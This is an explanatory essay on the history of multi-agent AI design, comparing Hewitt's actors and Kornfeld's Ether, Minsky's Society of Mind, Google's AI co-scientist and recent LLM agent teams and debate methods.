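Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat LLM agents much as Hewitt treated actors, as closed units that react to messages. They list three ways LLM agents break the usual assumptions. Their output is random, so the same message can get different replies. Their messages have no formal types. The meaning of messages can also drift from one round to the next without an obvious error at any step, so "keep costs low if you can" might become "keep costs low" and then "do not exceed last year's costs".

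Actor induction needs a guarantee about how every actor behaves. A random actor can meet this requirement. For example, the program of an actor that simulates the roll of a die shows that it always returns a whole number from 1 to 6, and other proofs can rely on this. The main obstacle is that nobody can give such a guarantee for a language model's decisions, because nobody programmed them. Older AI agents ran on beliefs, goals and plans that a programmer had made explicit, as Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) note in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, while an LLM agent's behaviour comes largely from a black-box model.

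Khan used a proof checker to verify programs that prevent several kinds of conflict between agents. Khan assumed that a model's output is fully determined by its input, and acknowledged that some guarantees weaken when it isn't.

Proofs about the ordinary code around the model are more reliable. The proof that the account actor is never overdrawn covers every possible sequence of requests, so it still holds if the customer is an LLM agent. A developer can also put a check between the agent and the account that lets through only positive amounts below 100, and prove that no other amount gets through. But these proofs don't stop the agent from misreading an invoice and withdrawing 70 that nobody owed, because that withdrawal satisfies every contract in the system.

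## How did Hewitt expect components that disagree to work together?

Hewitt expected components that disagree to work together as scientists do, by publishing claims, attacking each other's claims and carrying on without a referee. In his 1976 memo proposing a society of experts, he said his long-term goal was to build systems that approximate the behaviour of scientific societies, including how scientists construct, communicate, test and modify theories. He expected to borrow problem-solving ideas from the philosophers Karl Popper, who thought science advances by trying to refute bold guesses, and Thomas Kuhn, who studied how scientific communities keep and replace their theories.

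William Kornfeld, a doctoral student in Hewitt's group, turned the idea into a programming language, Ether. In *The Scientific Community Metaphor*, Kornfeld and Hewitt (1981) argued that science succeeds because many scientists work at the same time (concurrency) and hold different views (pluralism). They used a variant of Ether to imitate some of this in simplified form.

### Facts that nobody erases

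An Ether program consists of assertions and sprites. An assertion is a statement that some part of the program has posted, such as "Susan is a friend of Mary". A sprite is a rule that watches for assertions of a certain form and then acts, often by posting another assertion. The collection of assertions only grows.

Kornfeld (1980), in *A Synthesis of Language Ideas for AI Control Structures*, gave the example of a sprite that waits for two facts: that a person is sociable, and that this person is a friend of somebody else. Once it has both, it posts that the person sends the friend Christmas cards. The facts can arrive in either order, and either can arrive before the sprite exists. Different programmers can therefore write the parts separately, without working out which has to run first.

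An actor needs a destination for its results, but an Ether module only has to post them. Kornfeld illustrated the difference with a geometry program whose actors are points and lines. If the program has to find every rhombus in a figure, no actor is responsible for rhombuses, because nobody knew in advance which lines would form one. In Ether, a sprite can watch for four equal lines that form a closed path.

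Two coding agents that only add new posts, and never edit old ones, can't overwrite each other's work. If one later reaches a different conclusion, it posts a correction, as a scientist publishes a second paper. This method works better for findings than for bank balances, because two programs could still read the same balance and together pay out more than it covers.

Ether was convenient but could be slow. Any assertion might match any sprite, so in a simple implementation every search gets slower as the collection grows. To address this, Kornfeld let programmers write in terms of assertions and had the computer translate the program into messages between actors. The shared collection differs from the global state that Hewitt rejected because no component needs to see all of it at one instant, since a fact that arrives late triggers the same sprites as one that arrives early.

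### One guess and its refutation

Kornfeld (1981), in *The Use of Parallelism to Implement a Heuristic Search*, tested Ether on puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Each of the ten letters stands for a different digit, and the sum has to be correct. The program has an actor for every letter, digit and column of the sum. Whenever an actor rules something out, it passes this on to the other actors affected. Kornfeld found that ruling things out doesn't solve the puzzle by itself, even though there is only one solution, so the program also has to guess.

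For each guess, the program creates a viewpoint and an activity. The viewpoint holds the guess and everything that follows from it. The activity is the work of finding out what follows, and the program can speed it up, slow it down or stop it.

Suppose one guess is that D is 9. In the rightmost column, 9 plus 9 is 18, so T is 8 and the program carries 1. In the leftmost column, D plus G plus any carry has to equal R. ROBERT has no seventh digit, so this total can't be more than 9, and R must also be 9. But D already has the 9, so no digit is left for R, and R's actor posts a contradiction in this viewpoint.

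This triggers a sprite, which posts in the parent viewpoint, which does not include the guess, that D cannot be 9. The sprite also stifles the activity, ending all work still under way on that guess. Meanwhile, another activity has been exploring the guess that D is 5. The two guesses contradict each other but do not interfere, because each has its own viewpoint. The guess that D is 5 leads, after further guesses about other letters, to 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

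Here the refutation came from the same work that was developing the guess. Ether also allows for activities that Kornfeld (1979), in *ETHER*, called opponents. They run alongside an attempt to reach a goal and try to show that it is unattainable. Suppose one activity is trying to seat wedding guests at six tables so that nobody sits with an enemy. An opponent might find seven guests who are all enemies of one another. They would need seven tables, so the search can stop.

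Somebody also has to decide how much effort each hypothesis deserves. Hewitt called whoever provides the computing resources a sponsor, much like a body that funds research. In Kornfeld's puzzle program, each activity's "processing power" sets its share of the computer's time, and the program can change the shares as results come in.

When every guess got an equal share of a single processor, Kornfeld's parallel program was considerably slower than some of the alternatives. But Kornfeld also wrote parallel programs that gave more time to guesses likely to yield useful information, and one of these was faster on average than a program that tried one guess at a time, even on a single processor. The parallel program can compare partial results and shift time away from a bad guess, which the other program may have to explore to the end. Kornfeld described the gain as noticeable but not large.

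The puzzles were an easy test in one respect, because a contradiction in arithmetic is final. A stifled activity can never restart, which is harmless if D really can't be 9. In science a refutation may be wrong, because of a faulty instrument or a contaminated sample, so a community that worked like Ether would sometimes abandon a good theory permanently.

### What is an open system?

During the 1980s Hewitt turned from laboratories to offices, companies and the computer networks that connect them. In *Open Systems*, Hewitt and de Jong (1984) predicted that different people would develop an application's subsystems independently because of competition, cost, distance, and differences in goals and responsibilities. The subsystems would keep changing, and they would have no global objects and nothing in common except the ability to communicate. In his 1991 article on "open information systems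 semantics", Hewitt added that such a system can receive new information from outside at any moment and can always have outcomes that nobody anticipated.

A hospital, an insurer and a pharmacy that exchange records are an open system in this sense. None of them can inspect or redesign the others' software. The hospital may list a patient as allergic to penicillin while the pharmacy lists the same patient as having no allergies, and there is no master record to show which is right.

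Hewitt thought contradictions were inevitable in any large body of knowledge. In *Organizational Semantics* (1987), he attributed them to the number of sources, which contribute at different times and places, and to the number of connections between any one thing and everything else an organisation deals with. Contradictions are a serious problem for programs that reason by logical deduction, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a database contains both "the plant is safe" and "the plant is not safe". The first statement implies "the plant is safe or the moon is made of cheese", since an "or" statement is true if either half is true. The second statement rules out the first half, so it follows that the moon is made of cheese.

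Hewitt's example was the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. You can prove that the plant is safe on July 1, 1987 using a theory about emergency shutdown, and that it isn't using a theory about meltdowns. Each proof is correct given its assumptions, and logic provides no way to choose between the assumptions. A company setting a price has a similar problem. Its theory of profitability implies that it should raise the price, but its theory of market share implies that it should not.

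Hewitt's argument shows that contradictions are common and that deduction can't resolve them, but not that consistency is impossible. He relied partly on shifting the burden of proof to those who thought consistency could be achieved. Many companies, for example, keep one correct list of their customers' addresses. His case is stronger for predictions and trade-offs, where every usable model leaves something out and different models leave out different things.

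Hewitt also argued that even a system with perfectly consistent knowledge has to make decisions that its knowledge doesn't settle. When an account can't cover two simultaneous withdrawals, the order of arrival determines who gets the money, and nobody can deduce that order from the requests, the balance and the rules.

### Local theories and due process

Hewitt wanted to keep logic but confine it to what he called microtheories, small idealised models that are each consistent, such as a spreadsheet of projected sales or a simulation of a circuit. Changing a microtheory creates a new one. An organisation would need thousands of them, and he preferred small, oversimplified ones to large ones full of exceptions.

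Hewitt expected the parties to negotiate when their microtheories conflict. They compare the rival proofs to see which assumptions support or undercut others. At Diablo Canyon, the proof of safety may assume that backup pumps work after an earthquake, while the meltdown theory describes an earthquake that breaks them. The disagreement is then about whether the pumps would survive, and engineers can inspect them.

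Somebody still has to decide whether to run the plant, even when the parties disagree. In *Offices are Open Systems*, Hewitt (1987) proposed due process as a central activity of organisations. The parties present and debate their evidence within the time and money available, and the organisation records how it reached the decision. If engineers later find that the earthquake data were wrong, they can look up which decisions relied on those data.

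Due process is far less precise than Ether. Kornfeld's program had an exact condition for dropping a guess, but two negotiators can each conclude that the other's argument has failed. Due process produces a decision and a record that others can criticise, but the decision may still be wrong. Hewitt accepted this because he thought organisation mattered more than knowledge. He answered the popular slogan "In the Knowledge lies the Power" with "In the Organization lies the Power". His evidence was that the US National Security Council had almost unlimited access to the government's knowledge, yet its performance seemed to depend more on how it was organised.

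### The arguments of 1991

Les Gasser, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, examined Hewitt's programme as a possible foundation for distributed AI in *Social conceptions of knowledge and action* (1991). He objected that researchers usually started with a complete individual agent and added the others afterwards, and he wanted them to treat knowledge and action as social from the start. In a hospital, for instance, what counts as a fact depends partly on which records the staff accept and act on, so a list of what each person believes can't describe it.

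Hewitt's programme only partly meets this demand. Negotiation and due process are group activities, but they are built from actors, each of which has a definite behaviour before it belongs to any group.

In *DAI betwixt and between*, Hewitt and Inman (1991) argued that distributed AI should move from "intelligent agents" to a science of open systems. Their programme focuses less on how clever each component is than on what happens when many of them disagree. The new science would start from actors and concentrate on whether large systems are robust, manageable and able to grow. They expected decentralised systems to replace centralised ones, and processing conflict to become a main concern.

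In 2010 Hewitt was still working on the problem, under the name "inconsistency robustness". He criticized earlier approaches for denying inconsistencies or trying to eliminate them. He proposed information systems that would keep all original information, record where each claim came from, and store arguments for and against it, including arguments about arguments, without deciding which claims are true. The philosopher John Woods co-edited a volume on the subject with him in 2015, but few logicians accepted Hewitt's related claim that mathematics can prove its own consistency, which contradicts the usual reading of a theorem by Kurt Gödel.

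### Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025 Google announced the AI co-scientist, a team of LLM agents that proposes research hypotheses. Juraj Gottweis and colleagues described it in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025). The agents all ran on the same model, Gemini 2.0, but had different instructions.

Suppose a researcher asks which existing drugs might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. A generation agent searches the literature and writes a hypothesis that names a drug and explains why it might work. A reflection agent reviews the hypothesis as a journal's referee would, checks its assumptions separately and rejects it if it is plainly flawed. Hypotheses that pass enter a tournament with a rating of 1,200 on the Elo system, which chess players use. A ranking agent compares each hypothesis with one rival at a time, and the winner takes points from the loser. It compares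 the leading hypotheses through a simulated debate.

An evolution agent then writes new hypotheses by combining or simplifying strong ones. It keeps the originals, and the new versions must also compete, so a bad revision can't displace a good idea. Another agent summarises recurring criticisms for the rest of the team, and a supervisor divides computing effort among the agents.

| | Ether | AI co-scientist |
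|---|---|---|
| Revision | posts a new assertion; the old one stays | adds a new hypothesis; the old one stays |
| Criticism | contradictions and opponents | reviews and debates |
| What ends a hypothesis | a proof that it cannot work | rejection by a reviewer, or a low rating |
| Effort | a share of processing power for each activity | the supervisor's allocation; longer debates for leading hypotheses |
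| Participants | modules that programmers wrote | one model in several roles |
| Result | a solution to the problem | a ranked list for a scientist |

The first two rows and the rationing of effort match well. The biggest difference is what refutes a hypothesis. Anyone can check that D is not 9, but when a hypothesis loses a debate, the only evidence against it is Gemini's judgment. The co-scientist also has less pluralism than Kornfeld and Hewitt thought science needed, because the model may make the same mistake as a referee that it made as an author. Researchers can partly make up for this by adding their own hypotheses and reviews, and experiments can refute what the agents have agreed on.

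### How well did it do?

Google first checked whether the ratings tracked correctness on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers. The system's top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time, and higher ratings generally went with higher accuracy. This supports using the ratings for questions with known answers, but a new hypothesis doesn't have a known answer yet.

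Experts also compared the system's output on 11 research goals with that of three other models. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 (1 was best and 4 worst). With so few goals, that is only a modest lead over the 2.5 expected by chance. The experts rated it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

Laboratory tests provide better evidence. Experts chose five existing drugs from its suggestions for leukaemia, and three of them inhibited cancer cells in a dish. Another candidate, the experimental compound KIRA6, had a strong effect on one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 13 nanomolar. Many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients, but these results at least came from outside the model.

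The best-known test of the co-scientist concerned how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had found the mechanism through years of experiments but had not yet published it. After two days on the question, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first: the DNA picks up tails from different viruses, which let it enter different bacteria. However, the team had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and the system had access to that paper. Combining published findings quickly is useful, but the system had less left to work out than the comparison with years of experiments suggests.

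### Was the design really decades old?

In the conference keynote *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge (2026) described the co-scientist as structured "in exactly the way that was envisaged decades ago". He was referring to the original metaphor of multi-agent systems, a team of experts with different specialties who solve a problem none could solve alone. The co-scientist does divide the work that way, but its agents differ in their tasks and share all their knowledge, so "exactly" overstates the similarity.

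Ether is a closer match than that metaphor because it also has the permanent record, the critics and the rationing, but no influence is documented. Wooldridge pointed out a resemblance without claiming that one system influenced the other. Gottweis and colleagues cited the scientific method and game-playing programs that improve by competing against themselves to explain their design. Kornfeld and Hewitt had also started from the way scientists work, which is enough to explain the similarity.

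## How does Minsky's Society of Mind work?

In Minsky's theory, a mind is a huge collection of small processes that switch each other on and off. None of these processes understands anything, so none could take part in the debates that Hewitt wanted his components to have.

The theory grew out of the block-building robot of the late 1960s. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) recalled that the programs that found blocks through the camera were unreliable, so the group added programs that used touch sensors in the fingertips to check that a block was where it seemed to be. The robot also needed programs to plan each step and others to check that the hand had carried it out. Even the rule "don't take blocks out of the tower you are building" was hard to program.

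By contrast, a program from 1961 could solve college-level calculus problems with only about a hundred facts, most of them similar. Minsky concluded that an expert needs a lot of knowledge of a few kinds, while a child playing with blocks needs many kinds, such as knowledge of shape, space, time and balance. Each kind needs its own form and its own skills to use it, so he looked for a way to make many different methods work together.

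### Builder and its helpers

Minsky's main example is a child who builds a tower. An agent called Builder is in charge but does no physical work. It turns on Begin, which chooses a place for the tower, and then Add, which puts on one block after another until End finds that the tower is high enough. Add turns on Find, Get and Put. Find uses See to locate a block, Get uses Move and Grasp to pick it up, and Put uses Move and Release to place it on top of the tower.

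None of these agents can build a tower by itself. Builder contains only a few switches that turn other agents on and off. The skill depends on which agents turn on which others, so a list of the agents wouldn't show what they can do together.

Whenever an agent had to do something complicated, Minsky replaced it with a society of simpler agents. Otherwise, he wrote, the theory would resemble the famous chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside.

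Agents don't always work in a chain of command, as Builder and its helpers seem to. Suppose one block partly hides another, and See can't tell whether there are two blocks or three. Move could help by pushing the front block aside, but it needs See to check that nothing is in the hand's way. Each agent is then working for the other at the same time, so See needs a small temporary memory of its first job to resume it after the second.

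### Memories, expectations and goals

Suppose the child has just built a tower that stayed up because the widest blocks were at the bottom. According to Minsky, the child's mind forms a K-line, an agent that attaches itself to the agents that were active at the time. Turning on the K-line later turns those agents on again, which puts part of the mind back into its earlier state. The K-line does this without storing a description of the tower. If the child later starts to pile up books and this turns on the K-line, the agents that compared widths are ready to work.

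Minsky illustrated K-lines with an analogy from his student Kenneth Haase. Before you repair a bicycle, you smear your hands with red paint, so every tool you use gets red marks. Next time, you take out all the red tools at once. If you use other colours for other jobs, some tools will have several colours, just as one agent can belong to many K-lines.

The analogy also shows a difficulty, because a wrench that you try and find doesn't fit gets red paint on it too. Minsky said that K-lines would need cleverer policies to avoid this, as well as a policy for conflicts between the agents that a K-line revives and the agents already at work. If the revived agents always win, the child may lose track of the present problem, and if they always lose, the memory may be of little use. Minsky wanted memories to supply hints without taking over, but he thought no simple policy would revive exactly the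 right agents.

A frame supplies expectations. Minsky's book compares it to an application form with blanks, a passage Muco (2015) quotes in *The Society of Mind*, a set of slides for an MIT course on the book. Most of the blanks already hold a default, which the mind assumes until it learns otherwise. A frame for towers might have blanks for the bottom block, the top block and the surface underneath, with a flat surface as the default. If a toy box hides the lower half of the tower, a child still expects to find blocks there. Other frames describe events. A frame for putting a block on a tower would have blanks for the block, its starting place and its destination.

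Minsky explained goals with difference-engines, an idea he took from the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. A difference-engine contains a description of the situation it is meant to bring about, and agents that respond to particular differences between this description and the actual situation. Each agent acts to reduce the difference that triggered it.

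For example, suppose the description is of a straight tower of five blocks and the actual tower has three. The difference in height activates Add. If one block sticks out, that difference activates an agent that straightens it. If the child's brother knocks the tower over, the difference in height returns and building starts again, even though no agent has a plan for this kind of interruption.

The simple version of Builder also rebuilds a fallen tower, but only because it keeps piling up blocks. Minsky said Builder has a goal only if it contains something like a description of a tower. He thought it was pointless to ask whether such a machine "really" wants a tower.

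### Knowing what not to do

Find might pick the bottom block of the tower because it is the nearest. Minsky proposed two kinds of agent to prevent such mistakes. A suppressor stops the action after the bad idea occurs, so Grasp never closes on the block and the child has to think of something else. A censor acts earlier, on the state of mind that usually leads to the bad idea, so Find never considers blocks that are already in the tower.

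Censors save time, but they can also rule out good ideas. For example, a censor that stops a child from thinking about grasping blocks in the tower would get in the way when the child wants to take the tower apart. Minsky suspected that knowledge about what not to do could be most of what people know. This is hard to check because, as Singh points out, such knowledge does not show directly in what people do.

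Each suppressor or censor deals with a particular mistake. For more general faults in thinking, Minsky imagined dividing the brain into two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world, while the B-brain senses and acts only on the A-brain.

Suppose the top of the tower slopes and every new block slides off. Find, Get and Put each work correctly, so none of them detects a problem. But the B-brain needs no information about towers to detect that the same agents keep switching on in the same order, and to suppress some of them so that others can act.

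For the same reason, the B-brain sometimes interferes when it shouldn't. Adding up a long column of numbers also looks like a loop, and Minsky thought this interference might be why people get bored. He also warned that the system could become unstable if the A-brain and B-brain watched each other too closely.

### When agents disagree

The child also has an agent called Wrecker that knocks towers down. Wrecker and Builder both work under an agent called Play-with-Blocks. Wrecker may treat the tower as high enough to smash while Builder is still adding blocks.

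According to Minsky's Principle of Non-Compromise, the longer this conflict lasts, the weaker Play-with-Blocks becomes against its own rivals, such as Play-with-Dolls. If nothing settles the conflict, Play, the agent above Play-with-Blocks, weakens as well. Eat or Sleep may then take over, and the child might leave the blocks and ask for a snack.

Under the same principle, when agents disagree, their manager can also look for help from another agency. Singh describes this as bringing in a third agent with a different view of the problem, from which the conflict may disappear. Minsky's (1988) *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the US Office of Naval Research, gives similar advice for conflicts between two agencies of equal rank: "It's better to abandon both and try to find another one".

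Minsky used evolution to argue against compromise. A mutated gene may make a protein that does one job in the heart and another in the brain. At first the animal benefits, because one gene does the work of two. But later, almost any change to the protein that helps one organ will harm the other, so neither can improve much. An accidental duplication of the gene removes the conflict, because each copy can then specialise. Minsky thought a learning system should similarly treat a conflict as a sign that it needs a new part.

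This argument is good when half of each option is useless, as with a half-demolished tower, which satisfies neither Builder nor Wrecker. But if two cameras put a block at 30 and 32 centimetres away, 31 is probably a better estimate than either. Minsky acknowledged in 1988 that people can't always avoid weighing evidence numerically. The principle is best taken as advice about choices rather than measurements.

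Minsky also accepted that larger agencies might negotiate. For example, Builder could persuade Wrecker to wait for one more block, because a taller tower makes a louder crash. But he thought the smallest agents know too little to bargain.

### How a society of mind grows

In the early 1950s Minsky built a learning machine called the Snarc, with forty agents connected more or less at random. After each success, a reward made every agent more likely to activate the same agents again. The machine quickly learned easy tasks, such as finding its way through a maze while avoiding a predator, but never learned hard ones. In a complicated maze, the same agent might suggest a good direction at one moment and a bad one at the next. The reward strengthened both suggestions, and they tended to cancel out.

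Minsky concluded that learning has to take account of the goal each agent was serving. Pushing a block aside is useful when it makes room for another block, but if a child learned that pushing is useful in general, "you'd never get another tower built". One method is to reward an agent whenever it does what its immediate supervisor required. This is simple and fast, but it also rewards work that turns out to be pointless. Rewarding only the agents that helped with the main goal avoids this, but the system then has to trace which agents contributed, and it learns more slowly. Minsky thought minds probably use both methods.

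Rewards of either kind improve the agents that a mind already has. Minsky thought that some of the most important mental growth comes from new managers, and he named this idea Papert's Principle. Such growth depends on new skills, but also on "acquiring new administrative ways to use what one already knows".

The main example is an experiment by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. An adult pours water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one and asks a child which holds more. Younger children usually choose the tall jar, while older children know that the amount has not changed.

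In Minsky's account, the younger child already has the agents needed for the right answer. Tall signals "more" because the water is higher, Thin signals "less" because the jar is narrower, and Confined signals "same" because nobody added or removed any water. The child ranks these agents in a fixed order with Tall at the top, which often works because taller things are usually bigger.

The older child has two new managers, Appearance and History. Appearance is in charge of Tall and Thin, and gives no answer when they disagree. History is in charge of Confined, and decides when Appearance can't. If someone pours extra water into one of two identical jars, only Tall responds, so Appearance answers "more". If someone pours water from the wide jar into the thin one, Tall and Thin disagree, so History answers "same". The older child gets the right answer by organising the same three agents better.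 Putting Tall and Confined under one manager would make things worse.

Minsky also told a story about his five-year-old twins, Julie and Henry. Gilbert Voyat, a student of Papert and Piaget, showed Julie the jars. She said one looked as if it had more water, but he should ask her brother because "He has conservation already", using the psychologists' word for knowing that the amount stays the same. Minsky took this as evidence that a child can have the ingredients of a judgment without having organised them.

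### Agents that cannot understand each other

Minsky thought that most pairs of agents can't communicate at all, because the fewer things an agent does, the less likely its signals are to correspond to anything another agent does. A translator can match the words for bread in two languages because speakers of both know about bread, but an agent that bends a finger and an agent that detects an edge have nothing in common to translate. This doesn't matter within Builder, where Add only has to turn on Get. Get's wiring determines what happens next, so Get doesn't need to interpret the signal.

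Larger agencies also use different internal languages. In the 1988 report, Minsky asked how parts that communicate so little could cooperate. He answered that cooperation is less important than what he called exploitation. Specialised agencies "cannot understand one another", so each has to learn to use others for their effects without knowing how they work, as a driver uses a steering wheel.

Minsky gave an example of exploitation from his own experience. While trying to concentrate on a problem, he became sleepy, so he imagined that a rival, whom he called Professor Challenger, was about to solve it first. This made him angry, and the anger kept him awake. In his explanation, the agency Work could not switch off Sleep directly. He supposed that evolution had removed such direct connections, because an animal that could switch off its hunger or pain would soon die. But Work could call up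 a fantasy that aroused Anger, and Anger held off Sleep.

Other agencies have to manage these specialists, or the specialists will fight over limited resources. The managers would be overwhelmed by the details of what happens inside the agencies below them, so they have to work "only with summaries prepared by these subordinates". Builder needs to know that a block is on the tower, but not the angle of every finger joint. However, a summary can leave out something important. If Put signals that the block is in place but not that the tower is starting to wobble, Builder will add another block.

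Because agencies communicate so little, Minsky conjectured that the number of connections each processor needs would level off as parallel computers grew. This would make it practical to build very large machines from smaller ones.

Information still has to get from one part of the mind to another, and Singh describes several ways it can:

- **K-lines.** The sight of an apple can turn on a K-line that reaches many agencies at once. One responds with a colour, another with a taste and another with a price. The sender doesn't need to know how any of them represents apples, because the K-line made the connections during earlier successes.
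- **Shared wires.** Agents can attach themselves to random selections of wires in a common bundle. The wires mean nothing at first, but over time the agents at the other end learn which patterns matter.
- **Linked memories.** One agency may record a block's position in the room while another records its position relative to the body. Minsky's paranomes link these memories so that a change to one also changes the other, without either agency sending a message.

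Singh thinks that linked memories could be the most common method of the three.

Minsky's methods differ from Hewitt's in what a signal contains. An actor sends the content in a message to an address, while a K-line does little more than switch agents on, and those agents' own wiring and state determine the result. An observer of Minsky's society would see mostly switching, and its small agents, unlike Hewitt's experts, could not ask for reasons or give them. This makes the society harder to inspect, but it would explain why people can balance on a bicycle without being able to say how.

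The B-brain and the linked memories also break the actor model's rule that only messages can affect an actor. Minsky suggested that a B-brain might supervise the A-brain's learning "by making changes in A directly".

Minsky agreed with Hewitt about timing, though. When a friend called Jack arrives, the signals from his face and voice take different routes, so the agency for places may register his face first while the agency for quotations registers his voice first. Minsky concluded that no agent can know exactly what another is doing at the same moment, which is close to Hewitt and Baker's account of computing without a global clock.

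### Reviews and attempts to build it

The book was very popular. In 1991 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published reviews of it by Matthew Ginsberg, George Reeke, Stephen Smoliar and Michael Dyer, along with a reply by Minsky. Dyer concentrated on how to build frames out of networks of simple units, and proposed several alternatives to Minsky's design, including his own.

In his reply, Minsky also explained how agencies could pass on complicated descriptions. The sending agency rebuilds the idea step by step in its own terms, and each step produces a signal. The receiving agency responds to each signal with a corresponding step, and so builds its own version of the idea. This softened his earlier position, because the two agencies have to agree fairly well on what the signals mean.

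A more general charge is that the theory is too loose to test or build. Minsky's treatment of the water jars shows why it is hard to test. To the objection that very young children have concepts of quantity, and that many can count, he answered that such evidence "would only further support" explanations like Papert's, since it would show that children have skills they don't use. But if the children had lacked those skills, he could have said that the agents had not developed yet. Papert's Principle does make one claim that is easier to disprove, that teaching a child the missing fact should not be enough. Minsky wrote that children often can't apply such lessons outside situations almost exactly like the ones they were taught in, but he cited no study. The 1988 report also contained a more testable forecast, about the limits of large neural networks.

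The theory is hard to implement because it leaves many decisions open. A programmer would have to work out which agents take precedence when a K-line revives old ones, how a manager finds a suitable third agent, and how a mind discovers that Tall belongs with Thin. Singh adds that Minsky presented the theory in fragments and scattered the mechanical parts throughout the book.

Minsky had expected such complaints. In 1977 he predicted that some colleagues would "cry out for more lower-level details", and argued that details would miss the point if machines that used them could not think. He later gave a reason to expect an untidy theory. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), he argued that AI should imitate biology instead of physics, because the brain's abilities come from thousands of specialised systems and not from a few principles. This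 is a reasonable defence of having many mechanisms, but it doesn't help determine whether his are the right ones.

Some researchers built parts of the theory. Haase wrote NETPLAY, a program for simulating small societies of agents. Jaime Carbonell's 1983 method, derivational analogy, came directly from the K-line theory. Given a new problem, a program using this method retrieves the whole record of how it solved a similar one, including failed attempts.

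The book directly inspired a planning system that Pattie Maes published in 1989. Each module can perform one action. Modules gain activation from the current situation and the goals, and pass some of it to each other. The most active module whose conditions are met then acts, so the system can behave sensibly even though no module contains the plan. In the early 1990s Doug Riecken of Bell Labs drew on Minsky's theory for M, a program that combined several kinds of reasoning to assist people in an electronic meeting room. Robert Hearn's K-line Language (2001) made K-lines a basic element of a programming language.

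The most ambitious attempt was Singh's own, described in *Computing commonsense* (Singh, Minsky and Eslick, 2004). The design has perhaps millions of agents, only some of which are active at any time. Each active set is a "way to think", such as predicting what will happen next or remembering a similar event. Agents called critics detect when the current way is failing, and selectors switch to another. The B-brain became part of a stack of six layers, in which critics look for problems in the layers below.

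In one example, a robot plans a route past another robot, Robbie, who is talkative. Linked memories pass Robbie's position to an agency for social matters, which predicts a delay. A critic can then reject the route, although the agency that plans routes has no information about conversations.

In 2004 many of the critics existed only as sentences in English. In 2005, the year before he died, Singh completed a doctoral thesis with a smaller working version, in which two simulated people build a table together.

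In 2003, Singh thought there had been so few attempts because the theory was ahead of its time. In the 1980s and 1990s, few AI researchers could comfortably think about learning, language, perception and action all at once, and the field had split into dozens of subfields with different goals and technical vocabularies. Another, more practical obstacle, he added, was that nobody had found a good way to describe an agency at a high level and then translate the description into K-lines and other simple agents.

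The history of Soar, a program based on Newell's theory of the mind, suggests that the practical obstacles mattered more than Singh thought. Like the Society of Mind, Soar was meant to cover a very wide range of mental abilities, and researchers built successive versions of it. But Newell started from a small set of mechanisms, while Minsky proposed many and left others to fill in much of the detail.

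## Is a team of LLM agents a society of mind?

Few people tried to build Minsky's theory, but in 2023 several groups working on LLM agents adopted the name "society of mind". They kept his idea that many parts can do together what none can do alone, but their agents are nearly the opposite of his. Minsky's agents have no intelligence, differ from one another and can't hold a conversation, whereas most LLM agents could do any job on their team, many are copies of one model, and they talk in full sentences.

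### Five networks and a photograph

Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the most explicit claim of descent in *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*. They name two inspirations, Minsky's book and a 2015 proposal by co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber that one neural network could learn to question another.

One of their teams answers multiple-choice questions about photographs, such as "how many suitcases have tags?" Two of its five members, the organizer and the leader, are copies of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model that can't see images. The other three are vision models that are weak at language. The organizer reads the question and writes another, perhaps "what is in the picture?", and all three vision models answer it. The organizer uses their answers to write the next question. After a fixed number of rounds, it summarises the whole conversation, and the leader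 reads the summary and picks an answer.

The team got 67.42% of the questions right on the A-OKVQA test, against 60.3% for the best single model in the comparison. Accuracy rose gradually as Zhuge and colleagues increased the number of vision models from one to three. A more democratic version, in which the agents saw each other's answers and voted, did worse. Zhuge and colleagues suspected that the vision models understood language too poorly to vote well.

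The comparison gave the team an advantage, since the best single model did not use a large language model. Still, the team resembles one of Minsky's agencies in an important way, because its members have different abilities and the job needs all of them. The gap between the two versions also fits Papert's Principle, that better management of existing skills can matter as much as learning new ones.

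The other teams that Zhuge and colleagues built are less like Minsky's society of mind. The largest had 129 members and wrote prompts for an image generator. It had 26 artists, each with a style such as Cubism, and 50 critics from professions such as law, but nearly all of them were copies of ChatGPT with different instructions. The researchers thought the resulting images were more artistic, based on a preliminary look at a few examples.

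Guohao Li, another co-author, also led CAMEL, a 2023 project in which two copies of ChatGPT play roles, such as a stock trader who gives instructions and a programmer who carries them out. The CAMEL paper opens with Minsky's remark that the power of intelligence comes from diversity and not from any single principle, which fits oddly with a system made of two copies of one model. In the same year, Yilun Du and colleagues had several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They called this multi-agent debate a "society of minds" approach.

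### Does debate beat asking again?

Suppose three copies of a model answer an arithmetic question, two with 8 and one with 24. Each then reads the others' reasoning, and the third copy changes its answer to 8. This debate has corrected a mistake, but a vote on the first answers would also have given 8. Debate does better than a vote only when the majority is wrong and the minority persuades it, and it does worse when a wrong minority persuades the others.

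Debate also takes more computation than a single answer. Three copies of a model that debate for three rounds write nine answers, so a fair comparison is with one model that writes nine independent answers and picks the most common one. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) points out that Du and colleagues and other early debate researchers did not control for this.

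*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports such a test on small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on school maths problems, 6.6 on a broad test of knowledge and 5.7 on common-sense questions, but it had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers. Debate and voting generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because every agent rereads a growing transcript in each round.

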